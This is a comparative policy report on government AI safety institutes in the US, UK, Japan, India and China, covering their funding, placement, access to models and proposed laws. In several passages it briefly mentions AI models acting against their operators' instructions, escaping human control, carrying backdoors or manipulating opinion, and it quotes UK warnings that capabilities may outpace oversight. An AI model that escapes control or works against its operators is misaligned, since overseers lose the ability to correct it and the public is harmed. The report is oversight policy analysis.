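The administration defends voluntary testing in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It argues that American companies lead the world in AI, so the government should "partner with innovators – not stifle them". The administration also wants the best and safest technology in use quickly, because hospitals, banks and local utilities can use AI to find flaws in their software before attackers do, and a model that waits months for a licence cannot help them. BGR accepts that people may disagree about the length of the 30-day review but calls the voluntary system "a workable starting point".

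Companies may also give testers freer access when testing is voluntary and they expect useful advice, an advantage the fact sheet does not mention. If they risked losing a licence, their lawyers would check everything they sent to the testers. CAISI's access to models without safeguards suggests that companies are more open under the voluntary arrangement.

Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, criticised the June order for still allowing companies to release powerful models (JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026)). Companies that agree to testing may well be the more careful ones, since a careless developer can refuse. Even a careful developer may release a model after a bad result if a competitor is about to launch.

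Voluntary cooperation gives the government good information about dangers, but it provides no way to resolve a disagreement between a company and the testers about whether a model is safe. In June the government turned to export controls, which were compulsory and gave companies less certainty than a published rule would have. This weakens the administration's claim that avoiding a licensing law protects innovators from heavy-handed government.

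Congress could choose a middle course between the present system and a licence for every model. It could leave routine testing voluntary but require a company to answer in writing, before release, any finding that its model crosses a published danger threshold. CAISI could then keep its cooperative relationship with developers, while another agency could decide whether the answer was good enough. Neither of the two bills contains such a requirement.

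## The UK institute inside a ministry for technology and growth

UK AISI has no more legal power over AI companies than CAISI, but the UK government appears to take more notice of it than the US government does of CAISI. It spent most of its existence inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also promoted AI. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that department in July 2026 and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government. Responsibility for AI strategy and the public sector's use of AI moved with it, so the institute still shares a department with people whose job is to promote AI.

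### From taskforce to institute

The institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce on frontier AI led by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. That November, Rishi Sunak's government turned it into the AI Safety Institute without an act of Parliament. In April 2024 its staff tested publicly available models for hacking skills, knowledge of chemistry and biology, weak safeguards and the ability to act on their own. By May the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had released Inspect, a free platform for testing models, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*.

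Unreleased models were harder to get. Companies had agreed at the 2023 summit to let the institute test models before release, but Computer Weekly reported that a parliamentary committee was worried by accounts of developers not doing so. Access has since improved. By March 2026, the institute had access agreements with the major frontier developers, had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report (2026).

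The AI Security Institute reports a budget of £66 million a year and has priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. DSIT set aside £240 million for it over the four years from April 2026. That averages £60 million a year, slightly less than the current budget, but few safety bodies can plan so far ahead.

### What the institute tests and publishes

In its recent evaluation of hacking skills, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models lagged closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so the evaluation could not lead to a repair. It was more useful to defenders, who learned roughly how long they have before anyone can get a skill found only in closed models.

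Tests of closed models can lead developers to change them. Such tests revealed the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic credited to UK AISI in their safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan described the aim as finding vulnerabilities with developers and fixing them before wide use. The developer still decides which weaknesses to fix and how much to disclose about the fixes, so outsiders can count the institute's discoveries more easily than they can judge what developers did about them.

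### A department that measured adoption

Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, told a committee of the UK Parliament that the department's "first priority" was to use science and technology to grow the economy. Several DSIT units and programmes worked on AI investment and adoption:

- The Sovereign AI Unit, set up in November 2025, had up to £500 million to back British AI firms.
- AI Growth Zones were to attract data centres and jobs to five parts of the country.
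- AI Skills Boost aimed to train 10 million workers in AI by 2030.
- The Regulatory Innovation Office worked to remove rules that held back new technology, including AI in health care.
- The CustomerFirst Unit tested ways to improve public services with AI.

DSIT measured the results of promoting AI much better than the results of safety work. One of its key indicators was the share of businesses using AI, which rose from 10% in January 2024 to 25% two years later. It reported on the institute under a different goal, "technology you can trust", whose only indicator was the share of adults who had recently come across potentially harmful content or behaviour online. That figure did not measure the institute's performance. None of the department's ten principal risks concerned dangerous AI models, although one was failing to spot economically important technologies.

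Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict neglect in these conditions, yet DSIT gave the institute a large budget. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the government planned to put £1.6 billion into British AI firms and hardware, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. That is about seven times the institute's £240 million, whereas South Korea's science ministry planned to spend 224 times as much on AI performance as on safety. The two ratios cover different kinds of spending, and the British one leaves out £1 billion for research computers, but these differences in definition are too small to explain the whole gap. A likely explanation is that the institute had its own budget and the support of successive prime ministers, so it did not depend on how DSIT's managers divided their effort.

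Ministers did combine the two aims in their answers to Parliament. In February 2026 an MP asked whether existing models of the risks from frontier AI were adequate. Narayan answered that the institute worked with security experts "to ensure AI technology delivers on its potential for UK growth", as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. When asked in July 2025 about giving the institute statutory powers, Feryal Clark, an earlier technology minister, began by calling AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and said that existing regulators should oversee most systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

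In these answers, ministers present safety work as a service to growth. That is much milder than suppressing a test result, which DSIT is not known to have done.

### The move to the Cabinet Office

The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* sets out where DSIT's work went. The Cabinet Office took over the institute, AI strategy and public sector adoption. A new AI Taskforce close to the prime minister is to drive the overall strategy and "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth and public services. Online safety and disinformation went to the culture department, so the institute no longer shares a department with the officials who deal with most trust problems.

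Narayan became minister for AI in both the Cabinet Office and the business department and attends cabinet, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* (2026). One minister is therefore still involved in both promoting AI and making it safe. The Institute for Government, a think tank, found it hard to see why Burnham had dismantled a department it considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. It also warned that such changes can cost hundreds of millions of pounds and leave civil servants and businesses uncertain.

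The institute's main gain was more direct access to the prime minister. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was already the prime minister's AI adviser. In September, Leung also became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the new taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung knows the test results and now works among the people writing the growth strategy, but has to argue for caution in a unit set up to pursue opportunities.

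### Why it appears to have more influence than CAISI

In July 2026 Transformer reported that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Transformer also judged UK AISI to have more influence across government, although both bodies lack regulatory powers.

Funding probably explains much of the difference in what the two institutes find. UK AISI warned that month that cheap tests can understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model that fails to break into a test network after an hour might succeed with ten times as much computing power. An institute that can pay for the extra computing will find problems that a poorer one misses, and companies have more reason to listen to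 it.

UK AISI also has an advantage over CAISI in staffing, mainly because it has enough skilled people to test several models at once and still do its own research. Its research leaders came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and it recruits well despite paying less than companies do. CAISI's specialists are also among the best in Washington and include Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models.

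The institute's links with the security services help put its findings to use. The National Cyber Security Centre, for example, can turn a discovery about a model's hacking skills into advice for hospitals and power companies. Adam Beaumont, who became the institute's interim director in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the centre's parent intelligence agency. In October 2026 the institute and the centre jointly issued the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). CAISI also works with intelligence agencies, but the June order gave those agencies the lead on cyber testing. The British government, by contrast, still treats UK AISI as its main office for frontier models.

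The institute's access to the prime minister had the most visible effect. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026 about AI that helps to build its successors. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and published it that afternoon. But the letter strengthened a policy he had already chosen, as he had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. In the US, no CAISI finding is known to have reached the public through the president.

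The comparison is also somewhat too favourable to UK AISI. The US government had to decide whether to block Mythos, a decision with large commercial consequences. The British government has not faced a decision like that. Ministers can easily praise an institute that helps companies repair their models. Advising against the release of a model that the Treasury wanted British firms to use would be a harder test of the institute's influence.

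### Seventeen days without new models

The institute's good access to models depends on the US government as well as on the companies. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The institute regained access after 17 days, but it had no legal means of getting it back sooner.

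Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should rely less on early access. They suggest it could help build a British industry of firms that test AI for others. Inspect could become the standard tool, and the institute could help set the requirements that such firms must meet to win government work. The government thinks the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030.

The plan would give the institute useful allies but also a small dual mandate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri partly acknowledge this when they say that widening the institute's remit would need a political decision. An institute that had helped a British testing firm grow would have a reason to overlook that firm's mistakes. The institute could limit the problem by writing the technical requirements and leaving certification to the national accreditation service, which is close to what Cavanaugh and Camilleri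 propose.

They also want it to develop research on verification with ARIA, a public agency for high-risk research. That partnership would need care, because the government let ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, keep that post while taking a senior role at Anthropic. Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, has asked what checks the government made first.

### The bill that keeps slipping

The government once agreed that Britain needed a law on frontier AI. Before the institute dropped "Safety" from its name, ministers told the science committee that they would soon consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. They also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. By January 2026, a speaker in the House of Lords was complaining that the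 government had "stalled" and left companies unsure what to prepare for (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Pressure to regulate AI grew in the autumn. *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that speakers at an event in Parliament on 7 September called for licences for advanced AI and a statutory footing for the institute. The same month, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". By October, ministers were struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

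Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee then set out what a law might contain. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps. Britain has, for example, no legal power to demand access to models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt a release. The MPs praised UK AISI but noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. They also presented safety as a condition of growth.

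### The prime minister's statement of 30 November

Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees, that humans must always keep control of AI. He read out the institute's warning that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute's directors had called this highly uncertain. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reported that they also wrote that there is no known method for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. Both concerns are about safety in the strict sense, despite the institute's new name.

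The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails that Burnham wants other countries to accept in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

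The prime minister added that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely. The dual mandate now reaches the top of government, which may be the right place for it. Under Dewatripont and Tirole's argument, one decision-maker must hear both the case for promotion and the case for caution, and a committee of ministers can do that. But the announcement did not give UK AISI a seat, and the committee may hear the institute's evidence only when the prime minister or Narayan brings it.

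The institute's new work is to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meets in Miami and to offer its expertise to other countries. The Budget provided another £500 million, but the institute must share it with cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

### International principles first

Burnham intends to seek international agreement before introducing an AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order makes practical sense because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, and a British law has limited reach over what they do at home. Britain is also in some position to bring other countries together, since it holds the next G20 presidency and chairs an international network of AI institutes, as UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*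 (2026) notes.

The plan's weakness is that the United States may not agree to it. Hours before Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" at the United Nations in September, President Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Britain is also asking other countries for guarantees that its own law does not provide. Three of the guardrails, including independent checks and incident reporting, overlap with gaps that Byrne's committee found in Britain. Ministers could close some of those gaps while negotiating, and a working British system would give other governments something to copy.

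### A statutory footing, or room to change

| Question | UK AISI, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| How hard is it to abolish? | Easy in law: no statute protects it |
| Whom does it report to? | Cabinet Office ministers, with direct access to the prime minister |
| Can it see inside companies? | Yes, where they agree to it |
| Must anyone respond? | No known duty |
| Does it publish? | Yes, often, but with no known duty to do so |
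| What money and staff does it have? | £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff |
| Who chooses the head? | The government, with no safeguards in statute |

The first argument for a statute is that ministers can easily change the institute without one. In three years they have renamed it, narrowed its scope and moved it to another department without needing a vote. The present prime minister values its advice, but a later one could close it or appoint a more obliging head. A law could also make the institute answer to Parliament. In July 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026), as Byrne's committee was then called, asked to meet the institute and waited almost two months for confirmation.

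Supporters of flexibility fear that legal powers would damage the relationships the institute depends on. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that becoming a regulator would threaten the institute's status as a trusted technical body. Companies now show it some of their development methods as well as their finished models, and they might stop if it became a regulator. A detailed statute could also make it harder for the institute to change its research quickly as models improve, as it has done so far.

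These arguments are mostly about different laws. The Tony Blair Institute opposes regulatory powers for UK AISI but wants it to become an independent body at arm's length from ministers. The government likewise originally promised to strengthen voluntary cooperation. Parliament could protect UK AISI's existence and require it to publish an annual account of its findings without giving it power over any company. If it became independent, however, staff outside the Cabinet Office might lose the daily contact with decision-makers that seems to have served them well.

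A right to see models is harder to design. It would stop a careless developer from refusing a test, but it might not have ended September's interruption, since a company cannot easily obey a British law that conflicts with the wishes of its own government. A member of the Lords said in June that Washington had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes that month to cut off Mythos and Fable for anyone who was not a US citizen. If Parliament creates such a right, it could give it to a separate regulator that could ask UK AISI to run the tests, so that the institute remained an adviser.

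## Safety bodies shared between ministries: Japan, India and China

Twelve ministries and agencies and five public research bodies take part in Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), and none is fully in charge. UK AISI, by contrast, has belonged to one department at a time. India has planned a division of work similar to Japan's, while in China several ministries and the internet regulator each handle part of AI safety. Supporters argue that sharing brings in officials who know hospitals, banks and factories and gives them common standards, but it risks leaving nobody accountable for the result.

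### Japan's headquarters of ministers

Japan's parliament passed its AI promotion law on 28 May 2025, and the law took full effect that September. According to the Cabinet Office's outline, the law was introduced because Japan was "lagging behind in AI development and use" and because many citizens were worried about the technology.

The first reason shaped more of the text. Articles 11 to 17 of Japan's act set out seven kinds of measure. Five cover research, shared facilities, specialists, education and international cooperation, and only two deal mainly with harm. Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms. Article 16 requires it to study cases in which improper uses of AI have infringed people's rights, and then to give companies guidance and advice. The word "safety" does not appear in the government's English translation, and the act does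 not mention J-AISI, which had opened the year before.

Japan's prime minister convenes the AI Strategic Headquarters and directs its staff, and the Cabinet Office handles its paperwork. Only the cabinet ranks above the headquarters, and it must approve the national AI plan. This is a weak check because both bodies consist of the same ministers. Cabinet decisions are unanimous by convention, so a minister who strongly objects to part of a plan can bargain over it.

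The headquarters can still act quickly. The government adopted its first plan only in December 2025, but Claude Mythos and other new models soon made it look dated. The headquarters agreed on a second plan at its fifth meeting on 10 July 2026, and the cabinet adopted it four days later. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that the new plan calls for constantly stronger defences against cyberattacks and for cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers.

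Prime Minister Takaichi spent most of her remarks at the July meeting on investment and adoption, according to her office, but she also promised to review the AI law and strengthen J-AISI so that the government could evaluate powerful models. In October, a new council on AI and digital reform met for the first time, under the chief cabinet secretary. Its first three subjects were all about spreading AI through society, and it left "strengthening AI governance" until after the new year, according to the prime minister's office. The review of the law went ahead in the meantime.

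### An institute with twelve ministries behind it

J-AISI opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which the economy ministry and the Digital Agency supervise. In July 2024, its deputy director, Kenji Hiramoto, described it as a behind-the-scenes body that gives technical support to the Cabinet Office and other policymakers and does not regulate (JIPDEC's *AI規制について*, 2024).

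Three sets of meetings steer J-AISI. The Cabinet Office runs a liaison conference of ministries that sets government policy on AI safety. This conference was expected to meet two or three times a year, according to its founding paper, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024). J-AISI's director chairs a steering committee, which deals with the institute's own work and includes section chiefs from the ministries. Under its March 2025 charter, the committee meets about once a month, and a group of more junior officials meets about once a week. If a matter needs coordination between ministries, J-AISI has to ask the Cabinet Office for help.

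AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026) lists the police and the ministries of defence, health, agriculture and transport among the members. In subgroups on health care and robotics, companies, officials and specialists work together to write guidance for those fields.

In April 2026 the Cabinet Office published an assessment of the institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026). It found that J-AISI lacked the people and equipment to build its own tests or evaluate models, and had not checked models for backdoors or for whether they manipulate opinion. It also found that J-AISI was not leading the national research institutes with expertise in the subject, but only using what they produced. For example, the National Institute of Informatics made a dataset for improving the safety of Japanese-language models, and J-AISI supplied it to other countries under its own name.

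The electronics company NEC and other contractors built J-AISI's most concrete product, a tool that automatically checks whether an AI system gives harmful answers. J-AISI released the tool and its test data for anyone to use, according to AISI Japan's *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）*. A hospital supplier, for example, can now test its own chatbot at little cost. However, the government learns about a frontier model from the tool only if someone runs the tool on that model and passes on the results.

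The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of staff and money. J-AISI had 31 people, some of whom also worked elsewhere. Its director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group SOMPO. The economy ministry had reached the same conclusion in January, in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026).

A supplementary budget provided 8.8 billion yen, about $59 million, to strengthen J-AISI, compared with 380 million yen the year before. In December 2025 Takaichi told two ministers to build a staff of 200, similar to the British institute's. The Cabinet Office's roadmap plans slower growth, to 60 people in the 2026 financial year and 100 by 2028. Part of the increase depends on other ministries, which the Cabinet Office asked to lend 13 officials for one or two years each. Five of them would work on standards for particular sectors and three on security. Officials on such short terms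 bring knowledge of their ministries, but they may leave about when they have learned the work, which makes it hard for the institute to build up testing skills.

J-AISI's supervision is harder to change. The governing party wanted the Cabinet Office, which leads AI policy, to jointly supervise and help fund the institute, but that would require amending the law. The Cabinet Office also proposed a new statement of J-AISI's purpose, which includes making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. This would give the safety institute a dual mandate of its own.

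### The survey that some companies ignored

The Article 16 survey had a larger effect than J-AISI's guides, mainly because some companies did not cooperate when the government asked them for information. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026) reported that an official working group gave this as one reason for new legal powers, without naming the companies. The act requires businesses to cooperate with the government's measures but sets no penalty for refusing. A Japanese expert had told Schwab and colleagues that companies treat ministry guidance as an order, but some evidently do not treat requests for information that way.

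The working group had seven members: three academics, two lawyers, the head of an AI company and a representative of Japan's main business federation. At its first meeting, on 28 October 2026, members pointed out that Article 16 deals with harm that has already happened. Industry-specific laws do not fill the gap, because they mostly cover the use of AI and not the development and testing of models (Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討*, 2026).

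Three weeks later the group had an outline for a law with five parts:

- Providers of powerful AI must take steps to keep it safe.
- They must report serious harm and answer the government's requests for information.
- The government can recommend safety measures and, if necessary, order them.
- A company that refuses to report or disobeys an order faces a penalty.
- J-AISI gets a larger role.

A company could be punished for ignoring the government's response to its neglect of safety, but it would not be fined directly for the neglect itself. The rules would also apply to foreign services with a certain level of use in Japan. The outline does not yet set the size of the penalties, the level of ability at which the duties begin, or a date for a bill.

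It limits the new duties to AI that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear terrorism, or that could cause serious disruption by behaving unexpectedly. This includes models that find software flaws and models that act against their operators' instructions. Faked videos and biased hiring tools stay under existing laws and guidelines. J-AISI is to help the government study both under Article 16, a weaker provision.

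Companies disagreed about how much regulation was needed. Anthropic's Japanese branch told the group that voluntary efforts were insufficient and supported government oversight of the most advanced developers. Google opposed any duties that apply before release. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, feared that domestic companies would carry most of the burden if the rules did not reach foreign ones. The outline does cover foreign companies, but enforcing an order against one with no staff in Japan would be difficult.

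### India's three bodies

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology promotes the AI industry and also writes many of the rules for online services. A subcommittee on AI governance, set up in 2023 by a high-level advisory group, drafted the ministry's AI guidelines, and the ministry published the draft in early 2025. It received more than 2,500 submissions and issued the final guidelines on 5 November 2025, according to Mondaq, a legal commentary site.

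*India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) divides the work among three bodies. An AI Governance Group, drawn from several ministries, and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee provide strategic oversight. The AI Safety Institute does safety research and checks technical questions. In principle this avoids one of Japan's problems, because the institute does not have to settle policy between ministries. But the guidelines are not law, so the governance group could not force the health ministry or the central bank to follow its advice, and the cabinet could overrule it at any time.

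The institute is older than the governance group and the expert committee. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, announced it in January 2025 as a network, with a small centre and research projects at universities. On 15 February 2026, three months after the guidelines came out, PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary from the government's press office, still said that the guidelines "recommend" setting up all three bodies. Neither the group nor the committee was known to have met by then.

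A small budget may explain part of the delay at the institute. In March 2024, the cabinet approved about 103.7 billion rupees for the IndiaAI Mission, the national programme to promote AI, including 204.6 million for safe and trusted AI. That is about 0.2%, a slightly smaller share than South Korea's science ministry planned for safety and trust in 2027. Most of the rest went to computing power and finance for start-ups.

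The guidelines created no new duties and rely on existing laws on information technology and personal data to deal with problems such as deepfakes. Amal Mohanty, one of their lead authors, told DW that India's approach "promotes innovation and safety", and one of the seven principles in the guidelines is "innovation over restraint". Their main achievement so far is to give ministries and regulators a common vocabulary. It comes from one of those regulators, the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank. A committee of the bank had written seven principles for AI in finance a few months earlier, and the guidelines adapted them for the whole economy.

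The government regulated deepfakes without waiting for the new bodies. In October 2025 the ministry used its existing powers to propose changes to its rules for online platforms, and it adopted them less than four months later, in February 2026. Platforms now have to label AI-generated content and remove unlawful material within hours of an official order.

### China's expert committee

China's State Council, its cabinet, published the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017. The plan aims to make the country a world centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also called for China to have its first AI laws and ethical norms, and the ability to assess and control AI safety, by 2025. The science ministry leads an office of 15 government departments that carries out the plan.

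In early 2019 that office created an expert committee on AI governance, chaired by Xue Lan, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University. As with South Korea's first Safety and Trust subcommittee, a body set up to promote AI chose experts to advise it on the technology's harms. The office can ignore the committee, and the State Council can overrule both.

The Chinese committee's governance principles of June 2019 include fairness, privacy, shared responsibility and systems that are "safe and controllable". In September 2021 it published ethical norms with more specific requirements for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. Neither document carries penalties, but both showed officials and companies what the government wanted at a time when it had few binding rules for AI.

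### Standards with a regulator behind them

The binding rules came from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and six other government bodies, including the science and industry ministries, the police and the planning agency. They issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. The CAC had published a draft on its own in April, and the rules took effect in August. Generative AI services offered to the public that can influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The CAC leads this work, so responsibility for the shared rules is clear.

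China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set out what the assessment involves in its basic security requirements for generative AI, issued in early 2024. Under these requirements, a provider must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Human reviewers then check the model's answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The requirements became a national standard in 2025.

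This is the most effective output from the shared bodies in the three countries, in that it changed what companies have to do before a launch. It is less clear whether the change made AI safer in the sense used here. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the first group of risks on the list is content that violates "core socialist values". The list also includes discrimination, so a biased system could fail. But a model that gives polite answers could pass even if it would help an attacker break into a power station.

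TC260 first published its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024. The second version, published a year later, places more emphasis on models escaping human control and on knowledge of dangerous weapons. The framework is guidance and does not include a test that companies must pass.

In December 2024 the industry ministry also set up its own AI standards committee, whose work includes testing and AI risk. The ministry promotes the industry, while the CAC is mainly concerned with controlling what appears online, so their committees may choose different priorities. In February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, Chinese universities, state research institutes and laboratories launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its Chinese name puts development before safety. The association acts as China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes in international talks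 and has no power over companies.

### The planning agency's announcement

On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems (ifeng, *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, 2026). Such standards could cover a model's training and internal testing, which an assessment before public launch largely misses. This would matter most if a model acted against its developer's instructions before anyone outside had used it.

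It is unusual for this message to come from the commission, which coordinates the "AI Plus" policy of August 2025. That policy sets goals up to 2035 for spreading AI through the economy and society. The commission's support may help, because it has enough influence over investment to make other ministries pay attention. However, it does not run the registration system, so other bodies would have to do much of the enforcement.

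The promise of faster legislation follows several slow years. The State Council put a draft AI law on its annual legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but removed it from the 2025 plan. Parliament instead amended the Cybersecurity Law. Since January 2026, that law has included an article on AI that supports research and computing infrastructure and calls for better ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The Korean act covers the same two purposes over several chapters.

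### The seven questions

| Question | Japan's AI Safety Institute | India's AI Governance Group | China's 2019 expert committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| How hard is it to abolish? | Easy in law: the AI act does not mention it | Easy: it rests on guidelines | Easy: an office of government departments created it |
| Whom does it report to? | The IPA and its two supervisors, with policy from a conference of ministries | No reporting line set by law | The office for the 2017 plan, which the science ministry leads |
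| Can it see inside companies? | Only where they agree | No known power | No known power; the CAC has such powers |
| Must anyone respond? | No | No known duty | No known duty |
| Does it publish? | Yes: guides, tools and a yearly report | No known duty | It published principles in 2019 and norms in 2021 |
| What money and staff does it have? | 31 people in April 2026, with 8.8 billion yen to expand | No known budget of its own | No known budget of its own |
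| Who chooses the head? | The government, with no safeguards in the AI act | The government | The office that created it |

J-AISI is the most open of the three because it publishes a yearly report, most recently *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). Its access to companies is still limited. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum with Anthropic to exchange information on evaluation and develop tests together, a looser commitment than CAISI's testing agreements with five developers.

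### What sharing gains and what it costs

The claim about sector knowledge holds up fairly well. Computer scientists alone would not know which mistakes are dangerous on a hospital ward, and J-AISI's health care subgroup includes people who do. India's principles came from a financial regulator that had already studied how banks use AI. In both countries, though, this knowledge has so far gone into guides and principles, not into a public programme that tests products on the market.

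Common standards need enforcement as well as agreement. Japan and China both wrote detailed advice on how to test a language model. A Chinese provider that fails the test may not be able to launch its service, while a Japanese provider that ignores J-AISI's guide loses nothing unless a customer asks about it. The difference comes from the CAC's power over registration, not from ministries sharing TC260, which could have written the same standard for a single ministry.

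Japan's experience complicates both sides of the argument about ownership. The government took almost two years to say openly that its institute could not do what foreign institutes did, even though officials from most of the relevant ministries were supposed to meet every week about its work. The institute consists largely of meetings, yet during the 2026 review participants also complained that they had no place to discuss Japan's position in international talks, and asked for a regular forum where the research institutes could speak frankly.

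The shared structure may not be the cause. The Cabinet Office blamed a lack of money and staff, and CAISI, which has one parent department, is no better funded. Each of the twelve ministries may plausibly have hoped another would pay for J-AISI, but nothing published proves this. The shared structure did, however, leave the Cabinet Office responsible for AI policy without formal authority over the institute meant to inform that policy.

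Decisions appear to have been slower where ministries shared the work. India's platform rules, China's generative AI rules and the outline of Japan's new law each had one office in the lead and took four months or less from the first draft or meeting. Joint supervision of J-AISI, India's governance group and China's AI law have all moved more slowly. The comparison is rough, since a general AI law is a bigger task than a rule for online platforms, and South Korea's took more than four years from its first bill. Japan's outline is also not final, because the cabinet will need the ministries' agreement.

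Seven bodies signed China's 2023 rules and one of them led the work, which suggests that several bodies can share work while one is responsible for it. Japan could do the same by making one minister responsible for J-AISI's results while the other ministries keep sending it staff. The governing party's proposal to add the Cabinet Office as a supervisor would only partly achieve this. It would increase the number of supervisors from two to three, so the law would also need to specify which one decides when they disagree.
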